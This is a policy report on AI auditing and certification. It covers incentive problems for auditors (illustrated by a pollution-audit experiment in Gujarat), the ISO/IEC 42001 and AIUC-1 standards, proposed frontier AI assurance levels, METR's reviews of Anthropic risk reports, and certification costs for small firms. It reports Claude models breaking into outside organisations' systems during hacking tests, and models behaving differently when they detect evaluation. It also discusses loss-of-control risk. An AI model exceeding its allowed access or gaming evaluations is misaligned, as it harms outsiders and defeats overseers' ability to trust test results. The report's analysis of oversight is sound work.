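An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually direct evidence of what can happen when auditors no longer depend on their clients. From 1996, certain factories there had to hire an auditor each year to measure their air and water pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system.

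The old system already had safeguards much like those in ISO/IEC 42006. Auditors worked in teams of four with relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified them every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence.

Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

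The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits. The table shows these rules and how an AI scheme might copy them.

| Question | New rule in Gujarat | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | Researchers assigned one at random | The scheme assigns an approved auditor at random |
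| Who pays? | A central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900) | Applicants pay a fixed fee into a common fund |
| Who checks? | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings without warning | A second laboratory repeats a random fifth of the tests |
| What does accuracy earn? | From the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit | Auditors earn more when repeat tests agree with theirs |

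Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 41% did. Auditors placed 73% of their readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the experiment. Reported pollution also jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy.

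Plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, though the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if a few extreme readings are capped. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, so honest audits reduced the worst pollution without making most offenders comply.

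#### What AI certification can borrow

The results are a warning against relying on ISO/IEC 42006 alone, because rules on competence help auditors find problems but don't give them a reason to report them. Gujarat's auditors had qualifications, licences and limits on repeat work, and many still reported what suited their clients.

Low prices were also a warning sign in Gujarat, and buyers of AI certificates could check for them. A certification body that charges less than the cost of five days of a qualified auditor's time has probably not done five days of work.

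The experiment does not show which of the new rules mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the rules depend on each other. If auditors were paid more but not checked, they could keep the money and go on as before. Even with checks, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency if clients could choose whom to hire. The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the people repeating the measurements might have started to collude with the auditors.

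Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The plant still pays for its audit, but software now picks the auditor and the price is fixed. J-PAL gives no figures on whether the reports stayed accurate, so this is evidence that the reform is practical, but not that its benefits lasted.

Repeat checks should be easier for AI agents than for factories. A chimney's emissions change between visits, but a second laboratory can send the same prompts to a saved version of an agent. The laboratory would need to repeat each test several times because the answers may vary by chance. Management audits are harder to check this way because two competent auditors can disagree about whether a firm's impact assessment was adequate, and no measurement can settle the disagreement.

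A bigger difference is that Gujarat's plants were under a legal duty. In the year before the experiment, the regulator cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of them. An AI company that dislikes random assignment can switch to a certificate that lets it choose its auditor. A single certification body that adopted the Gujarat rules could therefore lose its clients to more lenient rivals, unless buyers refused the rivals' certificates. A gatekeeper could require the rules, as the card networks required PCI DSS. AIUC is in a good position to try them, since it already approves all of its auditors and could assign them at random.

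### When the model changes after the audit

Even an honest audit can become out of date. The recruitment software firm may pass in January and replace its language model in March. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that changes to a model, to the software around it or to how people use it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

Like an ISO 9001 certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit in each of the two years between full audits. The certified firm must promptly tell the certification body about changes that could affect its management system. The examples NABCB reproduces include a new owner, a wider scope and major changes to processes, but not a new model. The firm can therefore replace its model and keep its certificate, provided it follows its own procedure for testing the new model.

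AIUC retests certified agents every quarter, according to Schellman, which shortens the gap. Let *τ* be the average time between significant changes and *T* the time between tests. If the changes come at random, the share of the time that customers are using the version last tested is

(*τ* / *T*) × (1 − e<sup>−*T*/*τ*</sup>).

If a vendor makes a significant change every 60 days on average, customers use the tested version 16% of the time with yearly tests and 51% of the time with quarterly tests.

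Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and that a conclusion expire automatically when an important condition fails. If the same vendor needed ten days to have each new version tested, it would have a valid conclusion about 85% of the time.

| Arrangement | Share of time the tested version is in use | After a significant change |
|---|---|---|
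| Yearly test | 16% | The certificate stays valid |
| Quarterly test | 51% | The certificate stays valid until the next test |
| Expiry on change, ten-day retest | 85% | The conclusion lapses until the retest |

The third arrangement is better mainly because buyers know when the evidence has lapsed. Under the other two, a certificate looks the same before and after a change.

Expiry also has drawbacks. If every security fix cancelled the certificate, vendors would have a reason to delay fixes, so the conditions would have to allow urgent repairs. The auditor would also have to decide in advance which changes matter. The recruitment firm's system should probably be retested after a change of language model, but not after a change of colour scheme.

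Someone also has to notice when a system changes. The vendor has little reason to report a change that would lose it a certificate, and a firm that rents its model may not know that the supplier has altered it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want automated monitoring of fast-changing parts of a system, reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and periodic deep assessments of slower-changing matters such as safety culture. This suits AI better than a fixed calendar because a company's agent will probably change within a year, even if its chain of responsibility does not.

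### Proposals to change payment and oversight

Brundage and colleagues write about frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models, and propose four levels of confidence that an audit can provide. Many of their ideas about auditors would also suit audits of ordinary AI products. They want auditors to disclose financial ties to the companies they audit, and people who move between AI companies and auditors to wait before starting the new job. They also propose standard contract terms, which would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

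No source of payment for audits is neutral. In Stahl and Strausz's model, a certifier paid by buyers may profit from keeping the market opaque. Insurers have money at stake, but only for losses their policies cover. A common fund financed by fixed fees looks more promising, because a lenient auditor would earn no more from it than a strict one. Someone would still have to assign the auditors and check their work.

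Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. That body, created by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The AI version could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. This would go further than ISO accreditation, which is optional for certification bodies. It could also punish bad audits even when the client is satisfied and doesn't complain.

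The American reforms also stopped short of compulsory rotation of auditors, Duflo and colleagues recall, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the country's stock market regulator, supported it. Public companies kept choosing and paying their auditors, though a stronger supervisor now oversaw the auditors' work. A supervisor of AI auditors with the same limits would catch some bad audits, but auditors would still be tempted to please the companies that pay them. It would do more good if it also repeated a random sample of tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat, and published how often the repeat tests confirmed each auditor's results.

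Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems. They include AIUC's research fellow, Trout, and one of its co-founders. These organisations would gain work if audits became common, though the new overseer would also supervise some of them. Contributors did not have to endorse every proposal, so AIUC has not necessarily agreed to give up control over approving its own auditors.

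The British government treated AI auditing largely as an industry to expand. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and valued the market at £1.01 billion in 2024. It said the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to using AI came down. Independent auditors were a relatively small part of the market. The roadmap set out government support for them and explored ways to ensure high quality.

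The market would have to grow by about 30% a year for 11 years to reach £18.8 billion. That growth would require many new auditors before there were enough experienced ones to train them, a shortage ISO/IEC 42006 already makes allowances for. Supporting growth could therefore weaken audits unless checks on their quality increased too.

The government's website now marks the roadmap as a policy of the Starmer government, which was in office from 2024 to 2026. The label does not cancel the roadmap, but it is a reason not to count on its promises until the present government confirms them. In the meantime, British buyers who want an independently supervised auditor can ask for an accredited one.

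## 2025 to 2026: whether purchased assurance reaches frontier risks

Even an auditor with no reason to please the client examines only what the certificate covers, and a certificate that companies buy to win sales will tend to cover what customers worry about. Frontier risks are severe harms from the most capable AI models, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, loss of human control, or theft of the model. Many of the people they could hurt are not customers of the company that built the model.

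Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes small-scale harm to outsiders. On four occasions, Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems without permission while taking tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. These organisations had no part in the tests, so they had no contract in which to demand a certificate.

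### What customers would pay to prevent

A customer will pay for assurance up to about the amount it expects to save. A bank that uses an AI agent would lose money if the agent leaked account details or sent payments to the wrong people, so it has good reason to ask for proof that the agent has passed tests for both. If a stranger used the same underlying model to design a pathogen, the bank would suffer along with everyone else, but demanding proof about that risk would cost the bank money and do little to protect it. If the bank doesn't ask for that proof, the developer has little commercial reason to pay for it.

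Let *H* be the cost of a catastrophe, *δ* the amount by which an audit lowers its yearly probability, and *b* the share of the cost that falls on the developer's customers. The audit is worth *δ* × *H* a year to everyone together, but only

*b* × *δ* × *H*

to the customers. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the audit lowers its probability by one in 10,000 a year, and customers would bear 2% of the cost. The audit then saves the world $10 million a year on average and is a bargain at $4 million. It saves the customers only $200,000, a twentieth of its price. They would have to bear 40% of the harm before the audit paid for itself through their purchases. Even then, each customer would be tempted to let the others pay.

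Some risks to outsiders also threaten buyers. An agent that escapes its operator's control might start by deleting the customer's own files. Thieves who can steal a model can probably steal customers' data too, and the developer would lose a valuable secret. Purchasing should therefore provide some protection against both risks. The argument that it neglects outsiders is strongest for biological misuse, where the customer using the model may never notice anything wrong.

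### Other reasons to pay for an audit

If courts made developers pay for the harm they caused, a developer would have a reason to buy the audit even if no customer asked for it. But a company can't pay more than it has. If the developer in the example could pay at most $20 billion, the audit would save it no more than $2 million a year in expected damages, half of what the audit costs. Liability should work better on developers rich enough to pay the full $100 billion, provided that victims can prove which model contributed and that its developer was at fault. That would be hard after a biological attack, because the attacker might have used several models as well as material from a library.

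Companies that use AI may also want protection from lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what level of care courts will expect from a company that deploys a frontier model, and that a recognised audit would help the company show afterwards that it had been careful. Such an audit would give the company a stronger version of the defence that a certificate gives a purchasing manager. Companies seeking this protection will want whichever audit courts respect, which may not be one that examines frontier risks.

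Insurers' incentives are also limited because a policy covers only part of a large loss. AIUC's policies cover up to $50 million, so an audit that lowers the annual chance of a catastrophe by one in 10,000 saves the insurer of one such policy at most $5,000 a year. If the insurer covers 1,000 companies whose agents all run on the same model, a fault in that model could trigger all the policies at once, for a total of $50 billion, and the audit would be worth up to $5 million a year. Insurers therefore have a reason to ask about the model underneath an agent. But they can also exclude such losses, as some have begun to do, and their interest doesn't extend to a pathogen that a stranger designs with the model.

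Governments come closer than any other buyer to bearing the whole harm, since they have to deal with an epidemic whoever caused it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write frontier audits into their purchasing rules, with especially strong requirements for health and defence, and that they require frontier companies selling to the state to hold explicit insurance for AI risks. Central government would probably have to set these rules, because a tax office buying a chatbot has a budget and a deadline, and little more reason than a bank to spend money on preventing a biological attack. The government would also have to be willing to go without a leading model if its developer refused the audit.

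Reputation gives AI developers some reason to be careful, but a careful developer could still lose customers because a careless rival caused a disaster. Brundage and colleagues cite the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, after which distrust spread from company to company and lasted for years. This spillover gives the industry a reason to want every developer audited, but it weakens each developer's reason to pay for a strict audit of its own.

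Customers may also judge a company by the wrong part of its reputation. In public safety grades reported by Forkast, Anthropic came first overall but got only a D+ for its controls on large-scale or catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the same grade, and three other developers failed. A buyer who compared only the overall rankings would choose Anthropic without learning of the D+.

Cloud companies could in principle act as gatekeepers, as the card networks did for PCI DSS. Many customers reach AI models through services such as Amazon Bedrock, and developers rent large numbers of chips from cloud companies. A cloud company that refused to serve unaudited developers could affect what they do internally as well as what they sell. But the card networks had a strong motive to enforce the standard, because the banks that bear much of the cost of fraud are their customers. A cloud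 company earns money from developers and would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Google also builds frontier models, so it would be setting conditions for its competitors.

These pressures weaken the argument but don't overturn it. The most promising come from insurers with many policies on one model and from governments that use purchasing to protect the public. Both bear much more of the harm than an ordinary customer does.

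### What the two standards require

A standard can address a risk by requiring a process or by setting a test with a pass mark. Under a process requirement, a developer might have to assess whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon and record its decision. In a test, a panel of biologists might make dangerous requests, with a limit on how many the model may fail to refuse. A developer can complete the process and still release a dangerous model, as long as it has recorded its reasons, whereas a good test would prevent the release.

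ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for processes throughout, though its impact assessment could cover an epidemic. AIUC-1 adds technical tests, and under its societal impact principle, AI agents should have guardrails against being used for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm.

| Frontier risk | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and cyber misuse | A process for assessing harm to society, with limits that the organisation chooses | Guardrails on the agent, and tests for unsafe output |
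| Loss of control | The same process, with no test of whether a model resists oversight | Tests of whether attackers can misdirect the agent, which is a different problem |
| Theft of the model | A process for managing risks and resources, with detailed security left largely to ISO/IEC 27001 | Security of the agent, whose vendor often rents the model and does not hold a copy |
| Internal use before release | Covered if the organisation includes it in the scope | Outside the test of a finished agent |

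AIUC-1 is therefore the more useful of the two for misuse, but a pass mark that suits a bank may be far too low for catastrophic misuse. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 1,000 attempts to trick it. That failure rate would be excellent if the failures were invented legal citations. But an attacker who makes 5,000 attempts, each with the same independent chance, has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. A test for catastrophic misuse has to consider how long an attacker can keep trying, whether anyone would notice, and how much one answer would help.

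Loss of control is harder to test. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that capable models increasingly adjust their behaviour when they detect an evaluation, so good results may show only how a model behaves under test. A strict pass mark would not solve this, and could make it worse if developers trained their models until they passed. For this risk, a duty to investigate and explain may be the most that a standard can credibly require at present, but a buyer should not read a certificate based on that duty as proof that the model is under control.

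### Models that never reach a customer

AIUC tests the agent that a vendor submits, and AWS's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers four named services. A customer would learn nothing from either about a more capable model that a developer uses only for its own research. Such a model could still cause harm if staff gave it access to important systems, if thieves stole it, or if it ran without the filters on the public version.

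Anthropic had a model like this in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that it had no plans to sell. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models and includes a review before a model's internal use begins. One of its main claims is that catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is less likely to come from outside use than from use inside the company. If Anthropic is right, a certificate limited to products leaves out the internal use that is more likely to cause this harm.

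From May 2025, Anthropic released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For about eleven months, the filters did not run on chats with contractors, of which there were 133 million. That figure counts all the chats, not attempts at misuse. A tester who used only the public product would have found the filters working and had no reason to suspect the gap.

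Anthropic obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, before the gap opened. The case shows that a company can hold a genuine certificate while an important safeguard is missing elsewhere in its operations. It does not show that the auditor made a mistake, because the contractors' work may have been outside the audit's scope and a management system audit does not test every way of accessing every model.

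ISO/IEC 42001 could cover internal models, since Auditdata's certificate mostly covers AI that its own staff use. But the developer chooses the certificate's scope, and its customers have little reason to ask for a wider one. Outsiders can examine internal models if developers cooperate. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a pilot study of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally.

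### Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues designed their frontier audits to deal with this problem. They define a frontier system as a general-purpose one no more than a year behind the best, and they write mainly about developers that keep their models' weights (the numbers that make a model work) private. The auditor would use non-public information to verify the developer's safety claims and judge its practices against relevant standards.

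The audits would cover four kinds of risk. Intentional misuse includes cyberattacks and biological weapons. Unintended behaviour ranges from an agent deleting important files to loss of control. Information security covers theft of models and customer data. The fourth, which the paper calls emergent social phenomena, includes emotional dependence on chatbots and AI's role in self-harm. The list leaves out slower changes such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

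The audit covers the whole company because an accurate finding about one product can give a false impression of the developer. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor might examine the flagship chatbot and miss a riskier version made for one customer. Or the public service might have excellent passwords and rate limits while the model's weights sit on a poorly protected research server. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the public safeguards. According to the paper, thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

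To avoid such errors, auditors would examine the developer's models, software, and computing hardware, and how its managers make decisions. Hardware records matter because training and running a large model takes many chips. If a developer can account for only 80% of its chips' working time, the auditor has to ask how the rest was used. The developer may have kept poor records, or it may be running a model it has not disclosed.

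Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The table gives their view of each level in January 2026.

| Level | Typical duration | What the auditor can examine | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and some internal information | Possible now |
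| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Key systems in more depth, safety documents, records of decisions and staff from several departments | Early to mid-2026, with further investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models from the inside, detailed logs, and any area that causes concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All systems, hardware and governance, in enough depth to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

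At the two lower levels, an auditor can catch honest mistakes but might not catch a developer that set out to deceive. For example, an AAL-1 auditor relies on written statements about how the developer trained its model. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are out of reach for both technical and organisational reasons. The auditor would need logs with cryptographic proof of their origin, so that the developer could not secretly replace them, and a reliable account of how the developer used its computing power. The auditor would also need to look inside every model without making it easier to steal. Even AAL-2 required better ways to protect trade secrets and more agreement on methods. For the higher levels, Brundage and colleagues call for a programme of research and trials.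 They also expect a lead auditor to stay for years and bring in many specialists, and few organisations could supply such a team today.

Several people from METR helped write the paper, as did the two from AIUC, and it counts METR's earlier review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. That is a reason to check what METR's reviews found before accepting the paper's description of their value. AIUC's involvement also suggests that people who sell product certificates see room for a deeper kind of audit.

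### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with its conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions not detailed enough, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it that the risk was very low.

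Anthropic could probably have satisfied an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor with the same weak survey if it had recorded the result and told its managers. METR asked whether the survey supported the conclusion, and judging that requires expertise in AI risk more than in management.

Anthropic's August report raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

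A certificate that recorded only "low risk" would have left out the most useful part of this finding, the reason the risk was low. A buyer, an insurer or a government would want to know that reason because it affects whether the next model is likely to be safe. Good safeguards may also keep a more capable model safe, but if the risk is low because the current model can't do much damage, a more capable one may not be low-risk.

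METR's reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Customers could not have learned this from the published report.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but did neither. They found these weaknesses without running new tests on the models, so closer audits would probably find more.

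METR has since received better access. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis under this arrangement. This looks closer to AAL-2 than to the limited access of earlier reviews.

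In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But with extensive non-public data, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, a possible warning that someone who read only the headline conclusion would have missed.

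The closer access let METR see evidence that readers can't. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's companion study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The more a developer shows its auditor, the more the public may have to rely on the auditor's word, which makes the auditor's independence even more important.

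Preparing for outside review can also lead a developer to find problems it had missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of the four break-ins by its models. In August, while collecting transcripts to give METR, it discovered some that the search had missed, and one of these contained the fourth break-in. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

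Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing may be premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make claims about this risk that are precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. METR's reviews partly support this view, since METR gave reasoned opinions about Anthropic's arguments and did not measure the models against an agreed limit. But the reviews also show that an auditor can be useful without such a limit, by finding a bad survey or a conclusion that depends on the model staying weak. For loss of control, buyers and governments should want this kind of opinion for now and be suspicious of anyone who offers a simple pass.

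### An accord and a law that don't depend on customers

If customers won't pay for such audits, governments can ask or order developers to undergo them. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary.

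The companies set dates in December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports that each agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. Each also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by the same date. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in Anthropic's four incidents. The accord therefore addresses a harm to outsiders that ordinary purchasing tends to neglect.

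Its weakness is that a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, so the auditee-pays problem remains. Amazon and Microsoft, which have their own frontier AI safety policies, are not among the six signatories.

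An Illinois law of July 2026 is the first in any American state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

| | Certificates that buyers demand | White House accord | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Firms whose customers insist | Six signatories | Large frontier developers |
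| What makes them comply | Lost sales | A public promise | Legal duty |
| When | Already available | Auditor hired by the end of 2026 | Every year from 2028 |
| Main weakness for frontier risks | Customers seldom ask about them | No date for results | More than a year away |

If the law requires an audit, the developer needs one even if its customers won't pay for it. But a legal duty does not guarantee a demanding audit. If an auditor checks only that the developer followed a safety plan it wrote for itself, the audit will resemble a legally required ISO/IEC 42001 audit. The audit could be much more useful if the auditor can assess whether the plan is good enough, as METR did.

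Existing laws also differ in which risks they cover. Brundage and colleagues compared the frontier AI laws of California and New York with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. They judged that the state laws fully cover information security but only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, while the EU code fully covers all three. An auditor who checks only what the law requires could therefore examine the same developer more narrowly in California or New York than in the EU.

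The Illinois audits may never begin if Congress overrides the law. Anthropic drafted a federal bill that leaked in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts that it was clearly better than no bill, given how much state law it would have displaced. The draft may not become law, and a federal rule could require stricter audits than Illinois does, but developers still have some reason to wait before spending money to prepare for 2028.

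The accord is voluntary, but it would become a purchasing requirement if federal agencies bought frontier models only from companies that had completed the promised audits. As buyers, these agencies have a reason to care about people who are not party to the sale.

### Whether common certificates help or hinder

Ordinary certificates could make frontier audits less likely by reassuring people. A purchasing manager or legislator who sees that a developer holds ISO/IEC 42001 certification may assume that somebody has checked for the worst risks. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that a minimum standard can become a ceiling because companies stop once they meet it. Washington State exempted companies that had passed their yearly PCI DSS assessment from some claims after a breach. A similar exemption for AI developers with a general certificate would weaken their reason to pay for a deeper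 audit.

Certification could also occupy the people needed for frontier risk evaluations. Few employees at a developer understand both its models and its paperwork, and answering a certification body's questions leaves them less time to prepare for an evaluation by METR. This is probably a modest problem for the largest companies, which can hire more staff. The shortage of outside experts is more serious, because auditors who understand frontier models can earn money on simpler work.

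A well-run management system would still make a frontier audit easier. An AAL-2 auditor looks for model release checklists, records of who approved what, and reports of past incidents. A company that has followed ISO/IEC 42001 properly should already have many of these, so the auditor could spend less time confirming that records exist and more time assessing whether the decisions were sensible.

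Product certificates could help even more if they also required an audit of the model's developer. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model too. AIUC could revise AIUC-1 to require vendors to use models whose developers have passed a frontier audit. A bank would still ask for a certificate to protect itself, but its request would also lead to an examination of risks to people outside the bank.

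Such a rule would be hard to enforce at first, because there are only a few frontier developers and a small software firm can't threaten to leave all of them. If none had passed the required audit, AIUC would have to relax the rule or stop issuing certificates. The rule would be more likely to work if it had the support of insurers that cover many agents built on the same model, because they could charge less for agents on audited models and would have a financial reason to do so. AIUC could start by printing on each certificate which model the agent uses, whether anyone independent has audited the model's developer, and at what assurance level.

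## What certification costs smaller AI developers

The price of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit hardly matters to Google or Amazon, but it can be a serious expense for smaller developers, which build AI models or products without the revenue or compliance staff of the leading laboratories and cloud companies. If large buyers require certificates, some of these smaller firms may lose their market altogether. Others will keep selling but earn less, or wait months for sales they could otherwise have made immediately.

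### Where the money goes

Almost all published prices come from companies that sell audits, advice or compliance software, and the figures vary widely. For a first ISO/IEC 42001 audit, Vanta's *Preparing for ISO 42001 certification* gives $7,000 to $20,000. Elevate Consult's *Is Managed ISO 42001 Compliance Support Worth Your Budget?* reports quotes of $25,000 to $50,000 from BSI and DNV. But CertPro's *ISO 42001 Certification Cost*, citing BSI's own guidance, puts the typical fee at $5,000 to $25,000.

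The number of days an audit takes gives a firmer estimate. According to ISMS Directory, certification bodies charge an average of $1,500 a day for ISO/IEC 27001 audits in 2026. At that rate, the five-day audit Sensiba gives for a developer with up to ten people working on AI would cost $7,500. An ISO 9001 audit of a ten-person firm takes about two days, which would cost about $3,000 at the same rate. ISMS.online expects AI audits to become cheaper as more certification bodies gain accreditation.

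The audit fee is often the smaller part of the cost of certification. Many firms first pay a consultant to compare their practices with the standard. CertBetter's *ISO 42001 Cost Breakdown by Line Item* puts this at $1,500 to $2,500 for a small organisation with one or two AI tools. Fixing what the consultant finds costs more. In an example from RiskProfs' *AIMS Project Scoping & Cost Calculator*, 13 days of consulting costs almost $20,000, and the audit costs $10,000 to $15,000.

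The cost of certification includes staff time, which doesn't appear on any invoice. Elevate Consult estimates that a mid-sized organisation needs three to six months of full-time work to prepare, worth $30,000 to $80,000. It estimates a total cost of $85,000 to $150,000 for a firm with 50 to 200 employees. CertPro's total for small and mid-sized firms is lower, at $15,000 to $60,000, partly because its list of costs omits staff time.

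After certification, the firm has to pay to keep the certificate. Under IAF's *Determination of Audit Time of Quality, Environmental, and Occupational Health & Safety* (2023), each yearly check for ISO 9001 takes about a third as long as the first audit, and the renewal audit after three years takes about two-thirds as long. AIUC-1 requires an audit every year and technical tests every quarter. The Trust Architects, which prepares firms for AIUC-1, gives prices only on request.

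SOC 2 has the widest range of prices. *Simple Pricing*, the price page of the consultancy Foefox, estimates the auditor's fee at €10,000 to €20,000. ComplianceHub.Wiki reports that Vanta sells a SOC 2 package for around $5,000, and that Delve reportedly cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a penetration test. At $1,500 a day, $6,000 would pay for four days of work on SOC 2, ISO 27001 and the penetration test combined, so buyers have reason to ask how thorough the work was.

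Waiting for certification also costs money. A small start-up reaches its ISO/IEC 42001 audit in the fourth month, according to Sprinto's *ISO 42001 certification for AI-driven startups*. A mid-sized organisation starting from nothing needs six to nine months, according to ISMS.online's *How Long Does ISO 42001 Take?* The Cloud Security Alliance estimates that AIUC-1 typically takes four to eight weeks. If the buyers who insist on a certificate would bring a ten-person firm $40,000 of profit a year, a four-month wait costs it about $13,300, well above the estimated audit fee. The firm loses less if those buyers accept a promise to certify, and more if they sign long contracts with a rival in the meantime.

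### Audit time grows more slowly than the firm

IAF publishes a table of audit times for ISO 9001, and Sensiba publishes estimates of AI audit times based on ISO/IEC 42006. The AI estimates are based only on the number of people whose work affects the AI management system, and they stop at 175 people.

| People counted | ISO 9001, first audit | ISO 9001, days per person | ISO/IEC 42001, first audit of an AI producer |
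|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 days | 0.2 | 5 days |
| 100 | 7 days | 0.07 | 12 days |
| 5,000 | 19 days | 0.004 | No estimate |

A firm with 500 times as many staff needs less than ten times as many audit days for ISO 9001. Very small AI firms need the most audit days per employee, because Sensiba's lowest band covers one to ten people, so a company with two people would start from the same five days as one with ten.

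Larger firms can also shorten their audits in ways that a small firm can't. European Accreditation's *Question 37.11 Audit time determination* describes a certification body that counted a client's 240 staff as 98 because 140 of them did repetitive factory work. That lowers the starting audit time in IAF's table from nine days to seven. IAF also allows less time for a client with a mature management system or an existing certificate from the same body, but all reductions together cannot exceed 30%.

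A small firm should be wary of an audit that seems too short. Sprinto describes one that takes about three days, half a day less than the lowest figure in Sensiba's table.

#### What a certification body wants to know

A draft form from the National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI), which certifies organisations, shows what besides headcount can affect the price of certification. On the form, *Request For Quotation Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*, applicants state whether they produce, provide or use AI, which certificates they hold, and how far they want to combine their AI management system with their other management systems. They also rate themselves from 1 to 3 on factors such as sector regulation, high-risk uses of AI and dependence on suppliers.

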